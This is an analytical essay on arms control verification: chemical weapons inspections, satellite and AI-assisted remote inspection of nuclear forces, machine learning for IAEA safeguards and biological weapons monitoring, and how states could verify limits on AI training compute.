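The Chemical Weapons Convention worked best on weapons that states admitted having. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and inspectors watched them destroy it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both after the final deadline of 2012.

Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Inspectors had already found gaps in Syria's declaration but could not force the government to fill them. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. A fuller accounting was not possible until Bashar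 al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities have cooperated, and the British statement reports the verified destruction of 42 leftover chemical munitions in August 2026.

Russia's case is similar. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian operatives, and Russia denied it. Novichoks were not on any schedule until members added them in 2019. Britain also accuses Russian forces of using riot-control agents in Ukraine, which the convention forbids in warfare. In November 2026, Britain called on the OPCW to identify those responsible.

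In both countries, inspectors correctly confirmed the destruction of what the government had declared. They had no equally good way to find what it had left out, a weakness the IAEA also found in Iraq.

### Why chemicals and not germs?

Vaynman and Volpe give chemicals and biotechnology identical ratings, yet the chemical weapons ban has inspectors and the biological weapons ban does not. They attribute the difference to the two industries. By the 1990s chemical companies had been heavily regulated at home for decades, and government inspectors already visited their plants. Their methods were old and widely known, so a visitor would learn little that could help a competitor. The companies helped negotiators write procedures to protect the secrets that remained. Biotechnology companies opposed inspections because they were making new discoveries and wanted to keep them private.

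This explanation is plausible, and it fits the American drug companies' resistance to Russian visitors in the 1990s. But it relies on facts that the two ratings do not capture, and Vaynman and Volpe added them after they knew how each negotiation had ended. Someone with only the ratings would have expected both treaties to have inspectors, or neither. How many valuable secrets an industry still has, and whether it is used to inspection, may be better predictors than how widely the economy uses its products.

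### How often treaties have inspectors

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have built a database of arms control agreements made since 1817. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes its four linked datasets, which cover agreements, weapons and facilities, verification mechanisms, and the connections between agreements. In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days analysing the datasets.

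*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight: compliance checks by an independent body, self-reporting by states, consultation only, and no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

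Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with many members, an international body did the inspecting in 47 per cent of cases. International bodies also used cameras and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did.

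These numbers are rough. Wan and colleagues reserve the top level for independent bodies, but their examples include the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991, whose inspectors came from the rival state, and the SALT agreements, which relied on satellites. Their zero for the 2000s is also doubtful, since a 2006 treaty requires Central Asian states to accept IAEA safeguards. They describe the 40 per cent as a share of regulated weapons in a heading but as a share of agreements in the text, and a minor agreement counts as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements on six features of their verification, but its rankings change with the weight users give each feature.

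The database also doesn't show why so many agreements have no oversight. Wan and colleagues call this a fragile political choice. For some agreements, Coe and Vaynman offer a more charitable explanation, that governments could already see enough without inspectors. Testing this would require information about failed negotiations, which a list of signed agreements does not include.

### Where AI chips belong

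Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, and inspectors who examined a system's inner workings closely enough to tell the difference could learn about many other weapons and products. Their prediction concerns military uses of AI. They rate semiconductors only to show what would happen if they added components to their study.

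Baker is more optimistic but considers a narrower target, the development of AI systems that need thousands of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with preparation, verifying this would be no harder than the problems that nuclear arms control solved. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and a partial inspection system that they could complete quickly once they had the political will.

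Daley puts large computing clusters somewhere between silo missiles and biotechnology in how easy they are to verify. Clusters are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling, and their chips come from a few suppliers. But one cluster may run medical research, a commercial product and a military programme. An inspector who checked its workload could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

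Part of this disagreement is about what a treaty would limit. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large building with its own power supply, so it can be photographed, while the purpose of an AI system cannot. Narrowing the target in this way has worked before. The 1925 Geneva Protocol covers only the use of chemical and biological weapons, and an enemy would notice their use. A narrower target lowers L but does little to raise U, because the cluster still holds the secrets of everyone who uses it. AI companies also resemble the biotechnology companies of the 1990s more than the chemical companies, since their methods are new and valuable.

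Rules for AI would also become outdated faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Sarin has the same chemical structure wherever it is tested, but an AI inspectorate would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what states do with AI rather than what they possess. Violations of such limits would be easier to see, but other states could respond only after the damage was done.

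## Can satellites and AI replace nuclear inspectors?

A government that will not admit foreign inspectors may still agree to open a missile silo while a foreign satellite passes overhead. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes a nuclear agreement that would work this way. Igor Morić is a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, which published the report three months before New START lapsed. They expected Russia to keep refusing on-site inspections and thought a treaty as strict as New START was unlikely in the near term.

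Under Morić and Korda's proposal, the United States and Russia would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data and notifications. Satellites would replace the visits, with help from what they call "cooperative technical means". Under national technical means, each state promises only not to hide its forces from the other's satellites. With cooperative technical means, a state actively helps the other side check, by opening a silo on request, painting a code on a bomber or uncovering the warheads on a missile. Either side could also buy commercial satellite images and publish them as evidence of a violation, without revealing how sharp its own spy satellites' images are.

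The arrangement could be a treaty or an informal promise. The two countries have verified arms limits without on-site inspections before. They observed SALT II until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified it, and checked compliance mainly with satellites and listening equipment.

### A remote inspection of a bomber base

Suppose Russia declares 20 nuclear bombers at one air base. Under New START, American inspectors could travel there and read an aircraft's identification tag. A remote check starts with a radar satellite, which sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. An AI program finds the aircraft in the radar image, separates the bombers from other aeroplanes and helicopters, and counts them. Morić and Korda illustrate this step with 2020 images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base south-east of Moscow.

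When the sky clears, the system directs a satellite with an ordinary camera to the same base, and analysts read a code painted on each bomber's wings or body. They look up the codes in a database both governments share. If a bomber appears at the wrong base or stays abroad longer than the agreement allows, its owner has to explain why.

The codes would have to be large. Sharp commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 cm wide, so a digit seven pixels tall would be about two metres high. The fins that distinguish a nuclear-capable B-52 from a conventional one are about 30 cm long, so each would be about one pixel long.

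In this scheme the AI program only sorts images, and analysts can check its count against the photographs. Bombers are also easier to inspect remotely than missiles, because New START counts each bomber as one warhead, so nobody has to look inside.

### Counting warheads from orbit

On a New START visit, the hosts showed inspectors the front section of a chosen missile with its warheads covered, and the inspectors counted the bumps in the cover. In the remote version, the inspecting state names a missile and a time, leaving the host too little time to change the load. The crew removes the nose cone so that a passing satellite can see the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Morić and Korda think the host would not need to cover them, because a camera a few hundred kilometres away could not reveal how they are built.

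Remote checks would disrupt a base less than visits do, so an agreement could allow more of them. If 40 of a country's 400 missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks a year, the number of warhead-counting visits under New START, would have a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 40. Thirty checks would have a 96 per cent chance.

But an image cannot show what is inside a cone. Suppose a missile carries three cones, and its owner declares one warhead and two decoys. A New START inspector could test the decoys with a neutron detector, but analysts with only a photograph would have to assume three warheads. The scheme can therefore establish the maximum number of warheads a missile could be carrying, which makes it hard to add warheads unnoticed, but it overcounts the forces of a state that uses decoys. The two countries could instead return to START's method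 of counting a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile.

A state might also load missiles into silos it had declared empty. According to an American estimate from 2000, loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours. If a satellite passes once a day at a known time, a crew can finish between passes. If satellites pass every eight hours, at least one image will show the cranes and trucks. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone pass often enough. The crew could pretend to be doing maintenance, though analysts might notice that one base seemed to need far more of it than the others.

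### What machine learning already does

Machine learning, in which software learns to recognise patterns from examples, already helps the IAEA with a growing volume of images. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, Xinhua reported in *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2017 it acquired 556 commercial satellite images, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a rising workload and a strained budget, and announces a programme to find uses for AI across the agency's safeguards work.

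The clearest results come from surveillance video. Cameras in a nuclear plant record what happens between inspections, and most of the footage shows nothing of interest. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built a tool for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. According to the Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the events that inspectors must review closely from 700 in six months to 11. Euratom is now introducing it in plants across the European Union.

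*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026), which has co-authors from the IAEA, describes how the tool works. An existing vision model, trained on ordinary pictures, turns each surveillance image into a list of numbers that describes its contents. A much smaller program then learns from images labelled by an inspector to sort these lists into relevant and irrelevant. To save the inspector's time, the tool selects the images whose labels would improve the program most, and copies the inspector's labels to similar images. It repeats the training for every camera and every area of interest, because fuel ponds in different plants may look quite different.

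The 98 per cent cut measures how much work the tool saves, but a safeguards agency also needs to know how often the tool discards something important. The Joint Research Centre reports that the tool still finds everything that matters. Inspectors can test that claim thoroughly on routine activities, such as moving a fuel cask, but they have hardly any footage of a real theft to test it on.

The main task with satellite images is change detection. Software compares two images of the same site, pixel by pixel or object by object, and marks differences, such as a new building. Radar can reveal subtler changes. If the ground has not moved between two passes, the radar echoes match closely, but a truck crossing compacted sand disturbs the surface enough to spoil the match along its path. The IAEA already uses this method to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear sites. Morić and Korda suggest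 using it at warhead storage sites, where the host country might spread sand or lay metal chains across the access roads, and an AI program would alert analysts to unexpected tracks.

The IAEA also searches scientific papers, news, trade databases and social media for signs of undeclared work. Its software collects documents from the web every day, and analysts review and label them. According to Parada and colleagues, the agency has built prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. This helps with a weakness of keyword searches, which find only the terms an analyst thought to enter. A search for "centrifuge" would miss a paper that called the machine a "high-speed rotor".

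Large language models could summarise such material and link related documents, but they sometimes invent facts. One remedy is to have the model retrieve passages from the agency's own library and base its answer on them, so that an analyst can check the sources.

Test-ban monitoring has used automatic processing for much longer. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively stronger shear waves. To tell the two apart, analysts compare these waves and estimate the event's depth, since 30 kilometres down is far deeper than anyone has drilled. Computers at the test-ban organisation in Vienna combine signals from many stations into a first list of events, which analysts then correct.

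NET-VISA, a program developed by the computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth, estimates which set of events best explains both the signals that stations recorded and the absence of signals where they were expected. In tests they published in 2013, it missed around 60 per cent fewer events than the system then in use and found some that human analysts had overlooked. These tests measured how well the program detected and located events. Deciding whether an event was a bomb is a separate problem, with few recent examples to learn from because North Korea's six nuclear tests were the only ones in the world between 1999 and 2024.

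### Few examples and deliberate deception

Software learns to recognise cars from millions of photographs, but pictures of nuclear equipment are scarce. *Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) attributes the shortage partly to commercial secrecy and partly to fear of helping other countries build weapons. One solution is to generate artificial pictures. In 2022 researchers published more than a million images, some real and some computer-generated, of the steel cylinders that hold uranium for enrichment. *Using Object Detection to Train Better Image Classifiers* reports that when they trained programs on artificial images and tested them on real ones, the programs performed differently on two families of cylinder. A program that works on one kind of object may therefore do worse on another that people would consider similar.

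Newer models trained on both text and images may need fewer specialized examples. *FATCAT* describes a trial of such models on images from a training exercise, with people checking the results. This is a reasonable start, but a training exercise does not include an opponent trying to fool the software.

A state that intended to cheat would study the sensors. It could put an inflatable missile in an empty silo, or cover a real missile so that its silo looked empty. Morić and Korda suggest lighting the inside of silos, painting missile covers in distinctive colours and placing radar reflectors in empty silos. These measures would make decoys harder to build, but the same state would be installing the lights and reflectors.

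Even without decoys, a satellite image may be unclear. One commercial image of a submarine with open hatches shows five bumps that could be missiles or seals that keep water out. Government satellites take sharper images. In 2019 President Trump published a secret image of an Iranian launch site that showed details as small as about 10 centimetres.

States may also forge satellite images, and Parada and colleagues warn that AI makes this easier. They cite an older example from Sweden, where a state agency hid a government organisation's headquarters in aerial photographs by adding trees and fields. An inspecting state can guard against forged commercial images by taking its own, but the IAEA has no satellites.

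Large outdoor construction is the hardest activity to hide from satellites. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts that crews had to dig out about 1,100 cubic metres of earth for each American Minuteman missile silo, and that open-source researchers discovered 320 new silos in China in 2021. Activity inside a building is much easier to conceal. The IAEA, which has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, identified a new two-storey building at Yongbyon as a uranium enrichment plant in 2026. According to *Ảnh vệ tinh hé lộ Triều Tiên xây dựng cơ sở*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, analysts compared satellite images of the construction with state media photographs of a visit by North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. The photographs showed centrifuges on both floors, and the agency estimated that the building could hold up to 28 groups of them.

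This was skilful work, but it relied on pictures of the interior that North Korea had chosen to publish. The pictures could not show how much uranium the plant had enriched, or to what level. Inspectors with access could have measured both.

### What presence adds

Unlike satellites, inspectors can take swabs, weigh containers, open doors that nobody had mentioned and talk to people. One employee told a British inspector about smallpox work at a Soviet institute. Being on site also lets officials settle disputes on the spot, as they did over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

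Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) see remote monitoring as a complement to on-site inspections that could make them less intrusive and perhaps cheaper. They list tasks that matter for disarmament, including finding undeclared uranium mines, production plants and warhead stores. A state that displayed its weapons for a satellite would help with none of these tasks, because its cooperation covers only what it has declared. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a workshop in January 2025, concludes that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend what the agency should conclude. After losing access in Iran, the IAEA (2026) reported that for nearly a year it had been unable to verify uranium that Iran had previously declared, some of it highly enriched.

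Morić and Korda present the scheme as an interim agreement for a period when Russia will not permit regular visits, and they do not claim that satellites are as good as visits. The scheme would begin with a lower chance of catching violations, which they hope would improve as analysts learned each base's normal routine. At one point they write, more optimistically, that it could provide "the same degree of mutual transparency" as New START's system. This may be true for bombers and silos, but their own account of decoys does not support it for warheads.

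They also argue that visits rarely uncovered violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate is a better warning sign. Remote inspection would preserve this signal, since a state asked to open a silo would have to comply or refuse. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended New START, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. That is good evidence that governments can detect a large build-up from a distance. But American analysts were drawing on decades of inspections, and their knowledge of individual bases will become outdated.

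Remote inspection could make an agreement easier to accept, because a satellite that photographs an open silo during an agreed few minutes picks up fewer unrelated secrets than an inspector on site would. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that new ways of processing information, as well as collecting it, are likely to affect this trade-off between monitoring and secrecy. Better image analysis could reduce the satellite's advantage, because software might extract military secrets from thousands of routine pictures that no person would have time to study.

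Morić and Korda want a joint commission like New START's, where the two sides could keep talking and settle disputes. Russia postponed a meeting of that commission in 2022, so a new one would also depend on both governments being willing to attend. Under Morić and Korda's plan for warheads in storage, inspectors would still enter bunkers that a state had declared empty to confirm that they held no weapons, before satellites took over.

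## What would an AI verification system for biological weapons do?

A satellite can photograph an open missile silo, but a photograph of a biology laboratory shows little about the purpose of the work inside. An AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention would have to rely more on evidence such as scientific papers, purchase records and disease reports. The treaty has no inspectors to collect that evidence and no compulsory declarations to compare it with.

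### What the United States proposed

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump announced an American-led effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on the subject. He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic, said that many countries were continuing risky research into biological weapons and man-made pathogens, and called on every nation to stop developing such weapons. He said he hoped the United Nations would play "a constructive role" and described the project as an early test of how good AI was. He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would count as a violation.

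Officials gave more detail on 15 December, at a lunchtime event beside the treaty's annual meeting in Geneva. The first question on the official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, who suggested that AI could:

- improve the yearly reports that members exchange, and help governments compile them
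- flag potentially problematic research
- help countries monitor supply chains, detect a biological incident early and investigate where it came from
- screen orders for synthetic DNA

DiNanno mentioned verification again in the last paragraph of the speech, calling for "new thinking", but did not connect it to AI. Officials from three other departments described uses of AI such as designing drugs and tracking pandemics. A campaigner asked how anyone would make sure that AI-assisted verification worked and kept people's confidence, but the panel avoided the question.

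The arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders called the event a disappointment on his blog, The Trench. He had attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years and expected at least a concept note, but the American delegation issued no background papers. He thought the listed uses were only weakly connected to the treaty and mostly concerned what governments do at home rather than how they check one another.

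Eleven days before the event, Fluegel agreed that AI could not fill the gap in the treaty by itself. But the United States had resisted verification proposals for decades, and Russia had quickly called Trump's idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised diplomats to offer the administration something it wanted, such as a way to export American AI tools to poorer countries that need help with biomedical research and treaty reports, and warned that the administration might lose interest if nobody followed up.

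The 2026 negotiations give that warning some support. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed in February that a planned working group on verification look only at Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy them. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. CBW Events also reported that when the August session opened, the only new working paper came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) called the proposal a "significant milestone", but this was an article posted by a US defence university's research institute, not a statement of policy.

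### Comparing reports, papers and purchases

Helping with the yearly reports is the easiest of these jobs to start. The reports arrive as scanned forms, electronic templates and free text. A language model could extract the same details from each, such as a laboratory's name and the work it does, and put them in one table. An analyst could then see that a laboratory in last year's report was missing from this year's. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), also suggests that governments run such a tool on their own drafts. The paper attributes most missing reports to a lack of staff and time rather than to political resistance. At the time of the paper, nobody had used AI for these reports.

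Software that compares countries' reports under the Biological Weapons Convention has little to work with. Of the treaty's 189 members, 60 sent a report every year from 2020, and 35 had never sent one by mid-2025. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that 74 of 113 submitted reports were restricted, so the public could read only 39. Nor does regular reporting prove honesty. Only nine countries have reported every year since 1987, according to Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. They include Russia, although the Soviet Union's early reports left out its weapons programme. The software can find omissions and sudden changes, but it will not detect a lie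 that a government repeats every year.

The software can check the reports against outside sources. It can sort scientific papers and patents by topic and map which institutions work together. If a busy laboratory suddenly stops publishing, its work may have become secret, or it may have lost a grant. Looking for such changes would miss a laboratory that was secret from the start, because it would never have published.

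Purchases can reveal work that nobody publishes, as they did in Iraq. Customs authorities use a shared code, 3821, for the growth medium for bacteria, and a UN database holds each country's trade totals. A program could easily have flagged Iraq's 39 tonnes, roughly 200 times what its hospitals used in a year. But the totals do not identify the buyer or the use, and another 39 tonnes might not stand out in a country with a large vaccine industry. Identifying the buyer or the use would require company sales records or export licence applications, which governments rarely publish.

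The software would also have to recognise which goods are sensitive. Smith and colleagues report that public language models often misclassify products when given a country's export rules, because the rules have layers of conditions and exceptions. Some companies instead use a program that asks the exporter a series of questions and sends difficult cases to specialists.

### DNA orders, laboratory records and outbreaks

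Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders check both the genetic sequence and the customer. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the treaty already obliges members to adopt controls on synthetic DNA, and that they should do so through screening. Existing checks mostly compare orders with lists of known dangerous organisms, so they can miss redesigned sequences. An AI model trained on genetic data could estimate what an unfamiliar sequence does, and the supplier could hold worrying orders for a specialist to review.

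Monitoring orders to suppliers would help stop a terrorist group from buying what it needs. It would be less useful for judging whether a government is complying with the treaty, because a state with its own synthesis equipment doesn't need to order anything. Verification would also require suppliers to share their customers' confidential orders, which Stiefel and colleagues consider a significant obstacle.

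Laboratories also keep more digital records than they used to. Their systems log when someone enters a room, takes a sample from a freezer or uses a reagent. Software can learn the usual pattern and flag departures from it, for instance if staff withdraw a pathogen three times as often as their approved experiment requires. Drug manufacturers already use similar tools to detect faults. Smith and colleagues think this would mainly help national regulators, who visit laboratories only occasionally and have to reconcile several sets of records when they do.

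A foreign government could read those logs only with the host's permission, and a state making weapons could keep the work out of them. A shared ledger could store a hash of each record, a short code computed from its contents, which would expose later tampering but not an entry that was false from the start. Some clues are visible from outside the building, such as electricity use. High-containment laboratories need a lot of power for ventilation, so unusual use at night might point to undeclared work, although a new freezer could also cause it.

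After an outbreak, software could compare disease reports with the locations of laboratories to help reconstruct how the illness spread. Other programs learn the design patterns of particular laboratories from their engineered DNA and estimate which one made a new sequence. They need a sample of the organism and examples of the laboratory's earlier work, which a secret laboratory is unlikely to have published. They would also find no marks of engineering in a natural strain grown in bulk. At Sverdlovsk, a computer could have mapped the victims in seconds, but only with the information Meselson's team gathered by getting into the city and asking families where each person had been.

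Even a strong result might not lead to an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but Stiefel and colleagues point out that no international body has a mandate to investigate their alleged development or production.

### Five illicit facilities among 50,000

Suppose the world has 50,000 facilities that could work on dangerous germs, and five of them are secretly making weapons. An AI system examines data on all of them. It flags 90 per cent of the illicit facilities and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The second figure matters much more than the first:

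| Innocent facilities wrongly flagged | False alarms | Illicit facilities flagged, on average | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. Even if the system caught all five illicit facilities, that share would hardly change, because the 500 false alarms would remain. As in the earlier missile example, the cause is that most of what is tested complies, but violators are far rarer here.

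Even the worst row would give analysts a useful list of leads. They would have about 505 facilities to study instead of 50,000, and the list would probably include four or five of the illicit ones. If each facility took one analyst a day, ten analysts could finish in under three months. But treating every flag as proof of a violation would mean accusing 500 innocent facilities. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, an accusation based on the flag alone would be wrong about half the time.

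A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If analysts checked the 505 flagged facilities against separate evidence with the same error rates, about five innocent and four illicit ones would remain flagged. This works only if errors in the two sources are independent. For example, a legitimate anthrax vaccine plant might look suspicious in both its purchases and its publications for the same innocent reason.

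These error rates are also very hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.01 per cent, testers would need to run the system without a single false alarm on about 30,000 facilities that they knew were innocent. The detection rate is even harder to measure, because there are few known weapons programmes to test on. Most of those are decades old, so a system that could detect Al Hakam might still miss a modern equivalent.

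Stiefel and colleagues recommend that independent experts first find out which public data are informative, then test machine learning on them. After Trump's speech, NTI announced that it was pursuing a pilot project to test methods, but the announcement included no results. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year trial using public data and the yearly reports. The measures of success would be how complete the reports became, how many questions between governments the trial helped to resolve, and whether members found it fair. These would show whether diplomats found the system useful, but not whether it could detect a weapons programme.

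The same article suggests that a flagged state should receive a notice with the reasons and have time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, members could use the treaty's existing consultations. Some procedure like this is essential, because a government could otherwise publicise any of the 500 false alarms to embarrass a rival. Smith and colleagues warn that AI findings could make disputes worse unless there are agreed standards and a body to assess the findings.

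### Purpose and missing data

Even an accurate flag may not show whether a state is developing a weapon. Stiefel and colleagues distinguish a state's capacity (its laboratories, equipment and staff) from its capability (the knowledge to make a weapon) and its intent. Capacity is usually the easiest to see. Fort Detrick, the Maryland base that once housed the American weapons programme, has much greater capacity now than it did then, but it does peaceful research.

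Software can sometimes test whether the quantities at a plant fit its stated purpose. Suppose a plant says it makes a million doses of vaccine a year, which would take 2,000 litres of culture, but buys enough medium for 20,000. That difference is a good reason to ask questions. A small project with no such mismatch, such as the Pentagon's plant for testing how easily terrorists could make anthrax, would be much harder to judge. Even with complete, accurate records of that plant, other governments could have disagreed about whether its purpose was defensive.

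The designers would also have to decide what a weapons programme looks like. Many governments keep their own descriptions secret, and some experts fear that publishing an agreed one would teach cheats what to avoid. The system could instead learn what ordinary research looks like and flag departures from it. But it would also flag laboratories doing something new for good reasons, and a careful weapons programme would try to look like ordinary research.

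Data are also much richer for some countries than others. Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 facilities are in countries that publish a great deal, and the system has no useful data on the other 10,000. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would raise about 400 false alarms, all in those countries, and miss every illicit facility among the other 10,000. Poorer countries may publish little because they lack staff and computers, so treating missing data as suspicious would be unfair to them. Training and equipment could reduce this problem, but not where governments withhold data on purpose.

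### Fabricated evidence

A system that searches public information can also find planted material. *Evidence Poisoning*, Dekens's guide for analysts who work with public sources, describes how a false claim can come to look corroborated. Someone posts a forged screenshot, other accounts share it, a low-quality website writes an article about it, and an AI tool summarises the article. An analyst who later looks into the claim finds several sources that seem to agree.

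Counting copied reports as independent can greatly inflate the estimated chance that a facility is illicit. Suppose that chance starts at 1 in 10,000, as in the example above, and that a damaging report is ten times as likely to appear if the facility really is illicit. Five independent reports would raise the chance to about 91 per cent. If all five copied the same document, they would count as one report and raise it to only 0.1 per cent, which would still be too high if the document was forged.

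Genuine material can mislead too. A real photograph of a vaccine plant might circulate with a caption calling it a weapons factory, and a test for AI-generated images would not flag it. In an introduction to Dekens's guide, The Trench notes that people have sometimes planted such material years before the incident it was meant to explain. States accused of chemical or biological attacks have good reason to do this. A cheating state could also publish invented papers about routine research at a laboratory that makes weapons, or create so many false leads about other countries that analysts stopped trusting the system.

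The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* warns that generative AI makes fabrication easier and detection harder. Dekens advises analysts to treat an AI summary as a lead and trace each claim back to its origin. An AI system could do part of this by grouping reports that share wording or images and counting each group once. But it cannot determine from the copies alone whether the original was genuine. To check a suspicious purchase, someone would have to ask the supplier for its invoice or visit the warehouse. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, a text prepared for a UN committee, recommends combining AI with declarations, consultations between governments and, when necessary, visits.

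## What would a global AI safety protocol ask states to prove?

No international agreement yet limits how states develop advanced AI or obliges them to prove anything about it. The nearest equivalents are a few understandings between the United States and China. In September 2026 President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures include no verification or enforcement. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was not yet working in mid-November.

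After the two leaders met again that month in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

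### Six kinds of rule

Researchers have proposed much more demanding rules. Most of them concern training, the process in which specialised chips build an AI model from data. The enormous number of arithmetic operations this takes is called training compute, and researchers use it as a rough measure of how capable the model will be. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

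| Rule | What a state would have to show | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs | Every run above a threshold is on its list | Leave one off |
| Compute ceiling | No run went over the limit | Report one large run as several small ones |
| Required safety tests | Each covered model passed agreed tests before release | Submit a different model for testing |
| Limits on use | No AI system does the forbidden task | Do it inside a secret military system |
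| Pause | Nobody is training more advanced models | Train one on hidden chips |
| Limits on research | Nobody is working on forbidden methods | Run small experiments in private |

Most of these claims require proof that something did not happen. A laboratory can show an inspector a test it ran, but it can only rule out a training run by accounting for its chips so fully that too little computing time is left over for one.

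Daley examines the first rule by imagining an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it starts. Each country can still build whatever it likes, but its rival gets a warning. This is less restrictive than a ceiling, and a country might accept it if it expected any lead to be small and temporary.

Daley does not set the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight plans they compared include a ceiling, and that these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose Washington and Beijing choose 10²⁶ for their declarations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, on fairly optimistic assumptions. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 116 days.

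### Dividing the task

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear material and adapted it to compute. They chose to account for chips because electricity has too many other uses, while code and data take up too little space to find. In the US-China example, inspectors would have to confirm three things:

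1. The declared runs took place as reported and followed the rules. A laboratory might report 8 × 10²⁵ operations when it used 3 × 10²⁶. It might also report a run truthfully and hope that nobody notices a missing approval.
2. The declared chips did no other large job.
3. The country has no undeclared chips that could do one, whether in a secret building, in a closed-off part of a known data centre, or scattered over many small sites.

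If all three hold, no large violation is possible. A cheating state will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch a false report 90 per cent of the time, hidden work on declared chips 80 per cent of the time and a hidden data centre 30 per cent of the time, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30 per cent, and better checks on reports would not raise it. A state could also do half of a forbidden run on declared chips and half on hidden ones, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each part than for the whole.

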